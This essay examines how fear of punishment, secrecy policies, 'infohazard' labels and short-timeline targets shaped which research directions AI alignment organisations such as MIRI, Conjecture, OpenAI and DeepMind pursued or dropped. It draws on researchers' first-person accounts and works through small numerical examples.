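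This exchange shows how much can depend on a few words, but it barely addresses Taylor's complaints about discussion norms. Soares's comment doesn't mention the rule against asking colleagues about their work or the discouraged blog post. His silence doesn't confirm either one, since he said he didn't want to go through old conversations blow by blow. MIRI's 2018 announcement that it would keep most of its new research private makes the rule more believable, but it doesn't show what anyone told her a year earlier.

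A similar dispute concerns Anna Salamon, who then led CFAR. Taylor recalls Salamon objecting that a critic was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor thought Salamon wanted the community to agree on who its leaders were. Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, because the critic encouraged people to think worse of others but not better. That is a legitimate objection, but objecting to anyone thinking less of the leader would seriously hinder research. Salamon could have been objecting only to bias, but if Taylor took her to mean that no one should think less of the leader, Taylor would have had the same reason to keep quiet.

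Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, provides one piece of outside support. He recalls Taylor telling him, some time after 2016, that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt to build human-level AI. He thinks she wanted him to speak out against it. If he is right, she already disagreed with MIRI's direction and was looking for someone else to say so.

In the discussion under Soares's reply, one commenter suggested that MIRI's structure gave its researchers a reason to hold back. The commenter argued that honest economists hired by an advocacy group that calls taxation a disaster might hesitate to tell their boss if they found signs that some taxes help. The commenter thought MIRI had the same problem because it combined research with warnings about AI. Someone else objected that MIRI was plainly a research organization, since it had said almost nothing in public for four years.

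Taylor's account is mainly evidence about discussion, and she doesn't describe MIRI rejecting a technical proposal of hers. The forecasting post is the clearest case of suppression in her account, because the objection to it didn't depend on whether her estimate was right. She published similar work after leaving.

### Richard Ngo at DeepMind and OpenAI

Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) is mostly a history of how alignment researchers helped advance AI capabilities, but he also writes a good deal about his own behaviour. He describes sycophancy as a focus on short-term approval that leads people to flinch away from criticizing, contradicting or feeling cynical about the powerful.

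For example, Ngo remembers Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, arguing in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in AI algorithms would be safer because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo says he flinched from questioning whether he should take Altman at face value. He changed his mind only when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for chip factories, which would add to the supply of computing power. Ngo concluded that Altman had been lying about his motives. Altman could instead have changed his mind or failed to notice the inconsistency, but in any case Ngo had avoided an obvious question.

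Ngo's most concrete admission is that he strongly downvoted an old LessWrong post by Adam Shimi, one of the few early discussions of whether the community should criticize AI companies. He discovered this when he looked up Shimi's post while writing his own. A strong downvote counts for more than an ordinary one, and he thinks he cast it because he was scared that the alignment community would alienate OpenAI. Downvoting goes further than keeping quiet because it makes someone else's argument less visible. The vote is on record, but he is reconstructing his reason for it years later.

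Ngo also faults Paul Christiano for not publicly criticizing OpenAI while he worked there, and adds that he himself and most other alignment researchers at the company did no better. As Ngo understands it, Christiano opposed the push for larger language models internally. As in the cascade model, outsiders saw his choice to work at OpenAI but not his reasons or objections, so they took his presence there, and his good reputation, as support for the company's strategy. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* lists Christiano among those who favoured aggressive scaling, though Christiano told Ngo that he hadn't supported the scaling in question.

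Ngo argues more broadly that an extreme fear of publicly criticizing powerful people, along with strong norms of charity, kept the whole community from establishing common knowledge of who was reasoning in bad faith. For something to be common knowledge, people must know it and know that others know it. Ten researchers could each distrust an executive and all keep quiet because each thinks the other nine trust him.

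This is plausible but hard to check, because a community that mostly agreed with the AI companies would also have published little criticism of them. Ngo has already retracted one accusation after seeing further evidence. He had written that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how AI improves with scale. Ngo might say that he was corrected because he made the accusation openly, but the retraction also shows why people hesitate to make such accusations.

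Ngo connects conformity to research directions more directly in an earlier post, quoted in *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*. He says the community gave up clarity in thinking about advanced AI to conform to the "ontology" of machine learning, roughly its basic concepts. Agent foundations would suffer from this because it depends on other concepts. But Ngo himself has come to favour agent foundations, and someone who prefers prosaic alignment could describe the same change as researchers learning from the evidence.

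### The replies to Ngo

The reply that best supports Ngo came from a former member of DeepMind's communications and policy staff, who started there in 2018. The company monitored researchers' public statements for reputational risk as well as confidentiality, and anyone who caused controversy could expect a stern email or an unexpected meeting. Staff guided researchers to respond to questions about existential risk by calling such talk unhelpful alarmism. The safety team could publish more about its subject without censure only after months of internal advocacy. The former employee was still too cautious to say much more.

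This testimony is useful because it comes from someone in the department that applied the pressure. It also places the resistance among middle managers, not at the top, so an executive could honestly deny having silenced anyone. However, it describes only what DeepMind's researchers could say in public, and they may have argued freely with each other in private.

Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, gave a different account. He has found Anthropic's leaders generally reasonable and responsive to good arguments, though he joked that if they had fooled him, they would probably fool other people too. He avoids publicly denouncing or cheering for groups so that readers can take what he writes about research at face value, a policy an outsider could easily mistake for fear. He also publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work makes models more commercially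 valuable and he would have to fight colleagues to publish it.

As a remedy, Ngo wants people to presume that an argument is rationalization if it rests on hard-to-check claims about what would otherwise have happened, unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. Another commenter objected that this norm would require too much conformism and rule out too many good strategies. The objection seems right, because almost every alignment agenda rests on such claims, and the norm could easily become a new way to dismiss directions without assessing them.

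Dai made a more basic objection to an earlier post in the series. He thought that Ngo, like MIRI, gave too little weight to how bad people are at strategy and philosophy. Dai wrote that MIRI had planned for years to build a self-improving AI with a small team that might include only one philosopher. Ngo replied that Dai was probably overstating this, and that MIRI's plan could at least fail harmlessly because it began with theory.

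If Dai is right, more courage would have helped less than Ngo hopes, because a group can discuss a bad plan with complete candour and still adopt it. Dai himself had publicly criticized MIRI's plans when most of LessWrong supported them, and it wasn't enough. But both explanations can be true, because people who are bad at strategy especially need critics.

### Four motives for silence

Taylor's and Ngo's accounts both mix several motives for keeping quiet, which call for different remedies. Fear of punishment is the easiest to document. According to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, contracts at Google DeepMind in London barred staff from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives. Google said it wouldn't enforce the clause against former employees and had removed the lifetime part for new ones. CryptoSlate's *OpenAI, DeepMind insiders demand AI whistleblower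 protections* reported on a 2024 open letter in which thirteen current and former staff of AI companies wrote that some of them "reasonably fear" retaliation.

Both cases concern warnings about risk, not disputes over research agendas. A contract also doesn't prove that it kept anyone quiet. NDTV reports that current staff checked their contracts only after a former employee had publicly defied hers, so the clause can't have deterred those who didn't know about it. Better corroboration would be a record of what happened to people who argued against their organization's research direction, such as changes in their reviews and roles, compared with similar colleagues.

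A wish for approval leaves less evidence. An organization could look for it by asking researchers to rate an agenda anonymously and comparing the ratings with what the same group says in front of its founder. Ngo's downvote is weak evidence of this motive, although he calls it sycophantic. LessWrong doesn't show who cast a vote, so nobody at OpenAI could have thanked him for it. He may have been protecting powerful people out of habit, even when nobody would know, but he says he feared alienating OpenAI, which sounds more like a strategic judgement about the mission.

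Charity towards colleagues can also keep people quiet. Someone may suspect that a co-worker is rationalizing but think it unfair to say so without proof. This habit is often good for research groups. One could use Martin's double standard test to check whether charity is the real motive, by seeing who receives it. If the people commenting on Shimi's post assumed good faith from OpenAI's leaders but not from their critics, they were deferring to power. The comments are still public, so anyone can check.

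Loyalty to the mission is the hardest motive to judge, because the silent person may be right that speaking would do harm. Taylor felt restricted by MIRI's secrecy, while Ngo sees MIRI's willingness to give up prestige by keeping its research private as a sign of integrity. One check is whether an organization applies its reason for silence consistently. Taylor thought human-level AI was further away than her colleagues did. If MIRI also discouraged posts arguing that it was close, it was probably worried about the topic. If only doubters were told that forecasting was dangerous, the danger looks more like an excuse. Emails and drafts from 2017 could show which of these happened.

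People can also stop disagreeing instead of hiding their disagreement. Jan Kulveit, of the Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague, replied to Ngo that incentives usually change what people believe, and that intelligence just helps them find better justifications. A researcher whose beliefs have changed in this way has no hidden disagreement to report, so even an anonymous survey would record her as a sincere supporter of the agenda.

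### The limits of testimony

Ngo and Taylor both wrote after they had come to disagree with their former employers. Taylor acknowledges that events which seemed ridiculous by 2021 had seriously confused her at the time. Someone looking back after such a change of view could easily remember ordinary tact as fear, or reasonable doubt as cowardice. People who stayed and still agree are tempted to do the opposite, so Marks's favourable description of Anthropic needs the same caution.

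Ngo found an example of hindsight in his own thinking. Commenters pointed out that Yudkowsky, a critic of OpenAI's approach, had praised one of its early papers on training AI with human feedback, mainly for measuring where the method failed. Ngo said this moved him somewhat towards thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that only looked bad later. If so, some of the colleagues he thought had failed to speak up may have had nothing to object to.

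Privacy makes testimony harder to check. *Why I left Google DeepMind* avoids quoting private conversations without permission. It describes them instead, and warns readers that they can't verify the descriptions. This is considerate, but such descriptions leave out the exact wording, which the dispute between Taylor and Soares depended on.

Readers also hear most from people who joined famous organizations and went along with them for a while. Kulveit pointed out that Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo admires for his integrity, became well known by joining OpenAI and then leaving it, and that hardly anyone would have noticed if he had refused to join. Ngo admitted that he too has prestige and money from OpenAI.

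A single first-person account, even if entirely true, is weak evidence of how common silence is in an organization. People who felt free to argue have little reason to write about it, and many who didn't feel free will never write either. Suppose two organizations each have twenty researchers, and two people kept quiet about their doubts in the first and ten in the second. If each silent person has a 10% chance of eventually publishing an account, the first organization has an 18% chance of producing exactly one and the second has a 39% chance, so a single account is only about twice as likely where silence is widespread. Having no accounts is similarly weak evidence that everyone felt free to speak, since the second organization would produce none about 35% of the time.

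## Secrecy policies and the "infohazard" label

In November 2018, the year after Jessica Taylor left, MIRI put its secrecy policy in writing. Nate Soares announced that most of its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about open publication. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the step was useful, if only because it would generate data about the consequences.

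A secrecy rule can harm a research direction, even one that nobody dislikes, because people can't argue for work they aren't allowed to describe. Secrecy can also help, since researchers may explore stranger ideas in private.

### MIRI's reasons

Soares worried that alignment research could advance AI capabilities, but thought nobody could predict this well. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a computer's calculations and will never speed those calculations up, so it would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to how people discovered modern machine learning. MIRI didn't know which of these a successful theory of alignment would resemble, and finding out could take years.

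This worry had started to affect what researchers thought as well as what they published. Many flinched away from an insight if they hadn't yet worked out whether it could help someone build more powerful AI. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew nothing would be shared outside. The policy therefore let them wait to consider an idea's dangers until they wanted to tell outsiders about it. Soares wrote that MIRI needed researchers without "walls within their own heads".

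If he was right, the policy reduced self-censorship. The evidence is thin because it consists of MIRI researchers' reports about their own thinking. Taylor's account also suggests that secrecy can keep colleagues from talking openly with each other, which might do as much harm as the self-censorship it prevents.

Soares thought outsiders would lose little from the policy. Machine-learning researchers weren't using the theories MIRI had already published, and he kept meeting people who had read its papers and misunderstood their purpose. But he expected MIRI to get less feedback from visitors and outside researchers, and donors to find its work harder to judge. Drawbacks like these had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier.

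Soares acknowledged that short timelines weaken the argument for secrecy. If existing methods are about to produce human-level AI, a new theory has little time to influence anyone's capabilities research. But MIRI's staff disagreed about timelines, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if timelines were short.

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about, and the *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling this work back. Soares judged that the new directions had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in them to make them MIRI's main focus (MIRI, 2020).

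Outsiders know some themes of the failed work, such as finding a more transparent alternative to today's methods of training neural networks. But MIRI hadn't released the technical details, so anyone who wanted to try again would have struggled to tell whether the approach was wrong or the team had been unlucky. Because of the secrecy, the field learned less from the failure and Clark's experiment produced little data. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the failure itself, since most ambitious research fails.

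### Conjecture's three levels

Conjecture published its internal infohazard policy, partly so that others could hold the company to it. The policy covers only information that could directly speed up the arrival of human-level AI, and it explicitly excludes anything that would merely embarrass Conjecture. But it is still broad enough to bar staff from revealing even that the company was interested in using a published technique to train networks faster.

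| Level | Who may know | What it takes to make a project more open |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Every member and the coordinator agree |
| Private | Certain groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organization | Every member agrees, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
| Public | Anyone | Already open |

Connor Leahy, the coordinator, chose a secrecy level for each new project together with its leader, and he had access to every project. He made the final decision on adding someone to a secret. He also decided whether a leak was deliberate, and a deliberate leak would lead to immediate dismissal. If someone accused Leahy, a colleague would judge the case. Any project that could conceivably advance capabilities was supposed to start as a secret, and Leahy had to justify refusing a request for secrecy.

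These rules make it much easier to impose secrecy on a project than to relax it. Suppose a secret project has five members and a coordinator, and each has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to relax the secrecy. The chance that all six agree is only 53%. Conjecture used similar arithmetic to justify its caution. If each of 30 people has a 95% chance of keeping every secret, the chance that nobody leaks anything is 21%.

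Conjecture acknowledged that secrecy has drawbacks. It wrote that 99% of ideas are "brain food", whose whole value comes from sharing them, and that talking to many people about one's work helps a lot. Yet it wanted staff, ideally, not to know even how many secret projects existed unless they needed to. A researcher who thought Conjecture was neglecting her direction couldn't compare it with the alternatives, because only the coordinator was certain to know everything the company was working on and everything it had deliberately left out. She also couldn't check whether Leahy had weighed her proposal fairly.

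The policy did include some protections. Senior managers had to follow it too, and the whole staff would review it every quarter. Conjecture also said that knowing a secret was no sign of status, and that a junior engineer might know things a senior one didn't. It isn't clear how well these protections worked, since the policy describes only what Conjecture intended.

### How a label can close a debate

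One alignment researcher at first accepted the case for keeping dangerous ideas secret, but came to oppose most such secrecy after seeing it in practice. The researcher still thinks people should hide a completely new technique that makes training a hundred times faster, but objects to calling an idea an infohazard on much weaker grounds, which can end a discussion in several steps.

1. Someone has an idea that seems powerful and keeps it from most colleagues. They can't point out that it is wrong, or that somebody has already tried it.
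2. Nobody checks whether the idea is dangerous. Its inventor doesn't plan to pursue it, so a long literature search looks like a waste of time, and an experiment would mean doing capabilities research.
3. The inventor gains standing, as someone clever enough to have a powerful idea and responsible enough to hide it. If the idea is worthless, nobody finds out, so there is no penalty for exaggerating.
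4. Leaders, who usually know more secrets than anyone else, can defend a decision by citing reasons they may not share. Staff who suspect a mistake can't examine those reasons or compare what each of them has heard.

The critic had repeatedly gained access to supposedly dangerous ideas and found that they had been public for years, with mixed evidence that they worked. One explanation is that researchers rarely publish failures, so several PhD students may have already tried and abandoned an idea that looks new.

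None of these steps requires bad faith, although a cynical leader could exploit all of them. Supporters of an unfashionable agenda may be unable to present their best evidence or see the evidence for the agenda that beat it. Two of the four tests for a fair refusal are then hard to meet, because the relevant information doesn't reach the people who need it and new evidence has little chance of reopening the decision.

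The critic would accept the label only with strong empirical evidence for four things:

- The idea advances capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
- It works on real machine-learning systems at scale.
- The machine-learning community doesn't already know about it.
- It has no particular value for safety, so it would only advance capabilities.

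These conditions would prevent many false alarms, but they seem too strict as a rule for publication. Showing that an idea works at scale takes money and computing power, and might create the thing people were worried about. MIRI could never have met this condition, because it feared what others might build on its theories five or ten years later. The last condition would also allow publication of an idea that helped safety slightly and capabilities enormously.

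They work better as conditions for ending an argument inside an organization. A founder could reasonably keep an untested idea off the internet, but should have much stronger evidence before refusing to discuss it with a colleague or using it to reject her proposal.

### Thomas Kwa's year at MIRI

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) is a dialogue about a small team that worked under such restrictions. Kwa joined MIRI in September 2022 with Vivek Hebbar and Peter Barnett, and three more researchers followed. The team wanted to understand the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to new situations but its alignment does not. Soares mentored them loosely, for about four hours a day in one week out of six.

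Kwa recalls that the team feared spreading a way of thinking more than any particular result. The theory was that Soares and Yudkowsky had a mindset that was useful for both alignment and capabilities. If the team talked to other alignment researchers, the mindset might spread through that community to OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa later thought the team hadn't had enough evidence to believe this and should have shared more.

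Soares also withheld most of his detailed models of how AI would work from the project's own team, because the models were close to capabilities insights. According to Kwa, Soares thought that good researchers could manage without them, and that the team's chance of success was too low to justify the risk of sharing them. Kwa thinks full access would have made success more likely, though he isn't sure the project would have succeeded.

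Members could share their own ideas outside the group at their discretion, but needed Soares's approval to share his. In practice, they couldn't separate the two, because the point of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking. Before sharing an insight, they would have needed a long conversation about which of his ideas it came from. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything.

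The team eventually talked to Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who pointed out many problems with its research and its plan for having an impact. His main point was that the team's ideas were too similar to those of other computer scientists for many easy discoveries to be left. Kwa says he would have left the project sooner if he had heard these criticisms earlier. He had moved to quarter-time in March 2023, about halfway through, because the project wasn't producing enough concrete problems to work on.

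Fear, as well as secrecy, kept criticism away. Soares became visibly distressed when he thought someone had misunderstood him, and Kwa believes the team learned from this to disagree with him less. Kwa was afraid to raise many of his own disagreements. An outside critic would have been especially useful to such a group.

Kwa's colleagues were more positive. Jeremy Gillen found the secrecy rules basically reasonable and said he had learned more in his months there than at any other time in his life, although he agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment. Hebbar was still excited about a research direction he credited to Soares's mentorship. Barnett was disappointed with the results but thought he had become much better at thinking about alignment. Kwa didn't think the team should have expected to do better without Soares.

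Soares said he had reluctantly agreed to be a mentor after Hebbar asked him. Under their agreement, he said, the team's duty of privacy was to Hebbar and Hebbar's own judgement, not to him, though he conceded that the others may not have understood this. In a reply, the team acknowledged that Soares had insisted on secrecy in only a couple of cases, and that members had otherwise preferred to ask him. So the team had partly inferred the restrictions that held it back. Even in the dialogue, Kwa left out some details of their methods because he wasn't sure what Soares would want him to share.

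### Weighing a small chance of harm

One reader called the theory about the mindset an extraordinary thing to believe. The team replied with a rough estimate of a 15% chance that the mindset would be useful for capabilities. If it was useful, they gave it a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if members talked to many people without publishing. The danger that it would be both useful and spread was therefore about 2% with caution and 7.5% without. Earlier, when the methods had seemed more promising, the chance of usefulness would have been 45%, which raises the danger to about 7% and 22.5%.

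The team had worried about a case where it was unlikely to succeed but sharing its ideas carried a fixed 15% chance of greatly advancing capabilities. If that harm were as large as the benefit of success, a team with a 5% chance of succeeding would do more harm than good on average by sharing them. Soares added that he only thought he might have ideas that could speed up AI, a much weaker claim than being confident in any particular idea.

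This is a serious defence of secrecy. On the later numbers, talking widely raises the chance of harm by about five percentage points. If the harm and the benefit are equally large, talking is worth it only if it raises the chance of success by more than that, which an inexperienced team could hardly promise.

However, the numbers justify much less secrecy than the team practised. A private conversation with one trusted critic adds very little danger and could have saved months of work. The assumption of a fixed risk is also doubtful, because ideas that lead nowhere after a year of full-time effort are probably less useful to OpenAI as well. Kwa similarly argued that because the team was stuck, its secrets were probably not very dangerous and it had more to gain from mentorship. He suggested working in public until the results became impressive and only then going private.

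The estimates are also too rough to settle much. According to the same reply, it is hard to tell a 10% chance from a 1% chance for claims like these, so a leader who wants secrecy and one who doesn't could each choose a defensible number.

### When safety research speeds up AI

Researchers can also dismiss an agenda for its capabilities spillover without keeping anything secret. In 2022, Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika called for safety research with minimal capabilities externalities, meaning research that improves safety without making AI more capable in general. Whether a given spillover is acceptable depends on how hard alignment is, so this standard is less neutral than it sounds.

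Kwa drew a diagram that helps explain why, with capabilities on one axis and alignment on the other. In a simple version, people need R more units of alignment progress before capabilities advance by another C units and reach human-level AI. A project adds a units of alignment and c units of capabilities. It makes the remaining task easier if

(R − a)/(C − c) < R/C,

which simplifies to a/c > R/C. The table shows how much alignment progress people still need per unit of capabilities progress when C is 100. The ambitious project adds 10 units of each. The cautious one adds 1 unit of alignment and 0.2 of capabilities.

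| | Alignment is easy (R = 50) | Alignment is hard (R = 300) |
|---|---|---|
| Before either project | 0.500 | 3.000 |
| After the ambitious project | 0.444 | 3.222 |
| After the cautious project | 0.491 | 2.996 |

The ambitious project is better than the cautious one if alignment is easy, but harmful if alignment is hard. Two researchers could therefore agree exactly about what it would do and still disagree about whether to call it harmful. A founder who thinks alignment is extremely hard will see unacceptable spillover in most prosaic research, while one who thinks it is fairly easy will think that objection is fussy. A rule that minimizes spillover favours the cautious project in both cases, and so gives up most of the benefit if alignment turns out to be easy.

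Publishing interpretability research involves the same tradeoff. A finding about how a model works could help outsiders check its goals, but it could also give an engineer an idea for a better model. The critic of infohazard norms would mostly favour publishing. Capabilities researchers far outnumber alignment researchers, get faster feedback and share results more freely, so they lose little if one paper stays private, while alignment researchers may lose a lot. A supporter of MIRI's policy could answer that a small group with unusual methods is the most likely to find something the larger field has missed.

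Publishing also exposes mistakes. In a reply to *What just happened?*, Sam Marks said many interpretability researchers consider their field full of shoddy work and illusory progress. If they are right, outside criticism is especially valuable there, and a typical finding is less dangerous than it looks.

### The dispute over human feedback

The longest argument about spillover concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Paul Christiano and others developed RLHF at OpenAI as a step towards more ambitious ways of supervising AI. It later became part of ChatGPT, which brought many billions of dollars into AI.

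Christiano has defended the work, arguing that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good conversations. He also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an "overhang", in which people underestimate AI for longer and then make up the lost progress abruptly. For similar reasons, he preferred a world where training a transformative AI costs $10 billion to one where it costs $1 billion.

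Richard Ngo finds these arguments suspect, and credits Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, with explaining why. OpenAI had reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without it (parameters are the numbers that training adjusts). Ngo also pointed to an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which lacked RLHF and sometimes gave unhinged answers.

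This is decent evidence that RLHF made chatbots more pleasant to use. It may exaggerate the effect, because OpenAI had trained the smaller model to please the same kind of people who then judged it. The researcher Beth Barnes raised this objection, and Ngo thought it changed little. But the evidence doesn't show how much later a similar product would have appeared if alignment researchers had stayed away, and Christiano's defence depends partly on that.

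Ngo's reply to the argument about overhangs is stronger. Each researcher who speeds up one part of AI development assumes that some other part will still limit progress. But safety-minded people have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding, so eventually nothing may be left to slow AI down. Marks agreed that these arguments looked weak in retrospect. He thought most of Christiano's other arguments had held up, and that RLHF was a sensible first step because researchers can only tell whether a more complicated method works by comparing it with a simple one.

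Ngo concludes that the alignment community defended the boundary between alignment and capabilities far too weakly. One of his examples is WebGPT, an OpenAI system that could browse the internet. He remembers its lead researcher, John Schulman, presenting it as alignment work, roughly on the grounds that a model that can look things up would be more honest. As Ngo understands it, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code.

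### Overused, underused or uneven?

The opposite mistakes that Ngo and the critic of infohazard norms seem to describe mostly occurred in different places. The critic saw people in the alignment community hide untested ideas, while Ngo saw large companies develop products that plainly worked and call this safety research. People may overuse the "infohazard" label when secrecy costs them little money and underuse it when secrecy would cost them a lot.

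Ngo notices that the people who hold back tend to have the fewest resources. His examples are MIRI and a researcher known as Janus, who knew about chain-of-thought prompting (getting a model to reason in steps before it answers) over a year before it became common. As he understands it, she avoided publicizing the technique because it might speed up AI.

Jan Kulveit described a similar decision by his group in Prague. In early 2023, its members discussed how language models were limited by having no space to think, as people do on paper. They saw giving models that space as an easy way to advance capabilities, so they wrote nothing about it. He said that a group gets almost no credit for such restraint, and that his had trouble keeping people and raising money. This complicates the claim that secrecy brings status, since it may do so only when colleagues know that a group is withholding a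 dangerous idea.

These stories are also hard to check, because each concerns an idea that other people later made public. One reader suggested that researchers publish a cryptographic hash of an idea, a short code that conceals the idea but can later prove what they had written. Another reader had considered this and decided against it, because showing that the original idea was a good version would take a lot of writing and perhaps experiments. Hashes could still show how often a particular person's alarms were justified, which nobody currently knows.

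There is less evidence about whether the label depends on a person's standing. Soares controlled what the junior researchers on Kwa's team could learn from him, and Ngo thinks the community gave powerful people such as Sam Altman the benefit of the doubt for years. But neither case compares a senior and a junior researcher who had the same idea. An organization with Conjecture's rules could run a version of Martin's double standard test by listing every request to close or open a project and checking whether the coordinator treated requests from senior staff, or from supporters of the favoured agenda, differently from the rest.

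Inside AI companies, danger is only one reason to keep safety research private, and often not the main one. Miles Brundage cited limits on publication when he left OpenAI. Marks's unpublished research at Anthropic includes commercially valuable work that he would have to fight colleagues to publish, work that applies obvious techniques to the company's own training methods, and work that would reveal proprietary details of those methods. Some of the colleagues who resist publication want to win the commercial race, and others worry about speeding up competitors. An outsider couldn't tell these two motives apart, since the paper goes unpublished either way.

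Marks tests his own motives by asking whether he would be glad for every AI developer to know about his work. He would also like companies to be required to spend a substantial share of their computing power on research they publish.

Commercial secrecy can also distort how researchers choose between safety agendas. Suppose a company gets ten good results from each of two agendas, only one of which also improves its products. If it publishes two results from that agenda and eight from the other, a newcomer who counts papers will think the other is four times as productive.

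## Short timelines as a reason not to explore

A leader can also turn down a research direction because it would take too long, and may be right to do so.

A group's current agenda produces one unit of useful research a year. Testing an alternative would take the whole group two years and produce nothing in the meantime. The alternative has a 20% chance of working, in which case it would produce four units a year. If it fails, the group returns to its old agenda.

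If T years remain before transformative AI arrives, the current agenda produces T units in that time. Testing the alternative leaves T − 2 productive years, with an expected 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.6 units in each, so it produces an average of

1.6(T − 2).

This is more than T only if more than about 5.3 years remain.

| Years left | Keep the current agenda | Test the alternative | Gain from testing |
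|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 3.2 | −0.8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.4 | +0.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 12.8 | +2.8 |

The founder doesn't know how many years are left, though. Suppose she thinks three years and ten years are equally likely. Testing loses 1.4 units if she has three years and gains 2.8 if she has ten, an average gain of 0.7, so she should run the test. Refusing makes sense only if she puts the chance of the three-year date above two thirds, so thinking that AI might well arrive in three years isn't enough.

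She could also assign only some of her staff to the test. If a quarter of them could finish it in the same two years, and everyone switched to the new idea once it worked, testing would be worthwhile whenever more than about 2.8 years remained. But if the smaller team needed four years, the threshold would be 5.7 years, slightly longer than if the whole group ran the test. Lack of time is therefore a weak objection to an idea that a few people can test quickly.

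### The case for planning around an early date

People who expected AI to progress quickly have often been right. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo recalls a 2019 talk in which Jan Leike told DeepMind's safety team that human-level AI might be about six years away. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, was almost the only other person at the company who was sympathetic. Nobody had clearly built such an AI by 2025, but Ngo thinks events have vindicated Leike's underlying idea that existing methods would scale up easily. Short timelines were the dissenting view at DeepMind, so leaders who are sure that human-level AI is far off can neglect good ideas too.

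Short timelines may also deserve extra weight. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline is true. A commenter on *Broad timelines* argues that leverage is higher when timelines are short because fewer people are working on those scenarios, the world will have changed less by then, and the danger is greater. The commenter also finds it easier to think concretely about the near future. Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Allocating Risk Mitigation Across Time* argues from diminishing returns that if AI arrives early, people will have done less safety work in total, so each extra piece of work is worth more.

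In the example, a unit of research would have to be worth more than twice as much in the three-year case as in the ten-year case to cancel the average gain from testing. Some people who worry about AI probably think the difference is that large. Forethought's researchers are less sure. In the forum version of *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a note they describe as rough, they say that the usual argument misses "major countervailing considerations" and that people have neglected the expected value of the future in each scenario. Cotton-Barratt's paper also leaves the question largely open, and recommends a portfolio of strategies for different timelines.

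A theory finished two years after the deadline helps nobody unless people can use an unfinished version before then. A founder who says when she expects the deadline, explains why, and rejects a slow proposal on that basis is setting priorities.

### OpenAI's four years and MIRI's new directions

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised it a share of the company's compute. The team aimed to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligent AI within four years. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then scale up its work with large amounts of compute.

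OpenAI set four years as a target and didn't claim to know when superintelligence would arrive. But a target can exclude slow research as effectively as a forecast. With four years left, the test in the example loses 0.8 units, so anyone who proposed it would have been disputing the team's founding goal as well as its choice of methods.

MIRI responded to shorter timelines by exploring more. Its *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reported that senior staff now thought human-level AI would likely come sooner than they had believed. They pointed to growing funding and excitement, more scholarly interest, signs of profitability, and AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. AlphaGo's methods had gone from losing to the weakest human professionals to dominating the best in a few months, without a major conceptual breakthrough.

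MIRI's timelines had shortened moderately. Its researchers disagreed about timelines, and their combined estimate was still a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built human-level AI by 2035. MIRI wrote that shorter timelines change "what research paths are likely to pay out", and it began work on directions it called "very preliminary and exploratory". Since 2015, it had wanted to run several research programmes once it could support a larger team. It also said it would keep working on agent foundations. A year later, Nate Soares wrote that "haste is essential", but he also described the old and new research as running in parallel.

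Agent foundations still lost its place as MIRI's top priority. MIRI later described 2017 to 2020 as a period when its primary focus shifted to engineering-heavy research. The shift seems to have been mostly prioritization, because MIRI published its reasons and continued the older work. But outsiders could check only some of those reasons, since MIRI kept the new research private and called its list of evidence far from exhaustive.

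MIRI's records also show how hard it is to estimate a direction's chances. MIRI forecast its progress in five research areas on a scale from 1 to 5 and later scored the results itself. Of its ten forecasts for 2015 and 2016, five were exactly right and four were off by at least two points. For 2017, it forecast a 1 for robust delegation, roughly the problem of building an AI that reliably pursues someone else's goals, but *2017 in review* (2018) scored the year's progress at 4. MIRI warned in *2018 research plans and predictions* that its new categories made its 2016 forecasts look better than they were, because merging old categories let opposite mistakes cancel out.

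If an organization has this much trouble predicting a year of its own research, a founder can't know that an untested agenda has a 20% chance of success. In the example, a 10% chance would raise the break-even point to 8.7 years, and a 40% chance would lower it to 3.7. So two founders who agree on when AI will arrive could reasonably disagree about running the test.

### How a date becomes pressure

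A short deadline can set a standard that no slow proposal could meet. With three years left, the alternative in the example would need a two-thirds chance of success to be worth testing. Its supporters can't show that its chances are that good, because the evidence would come from the test. With two years left, it wouldn't be worth testing even if it were certain to succeed.

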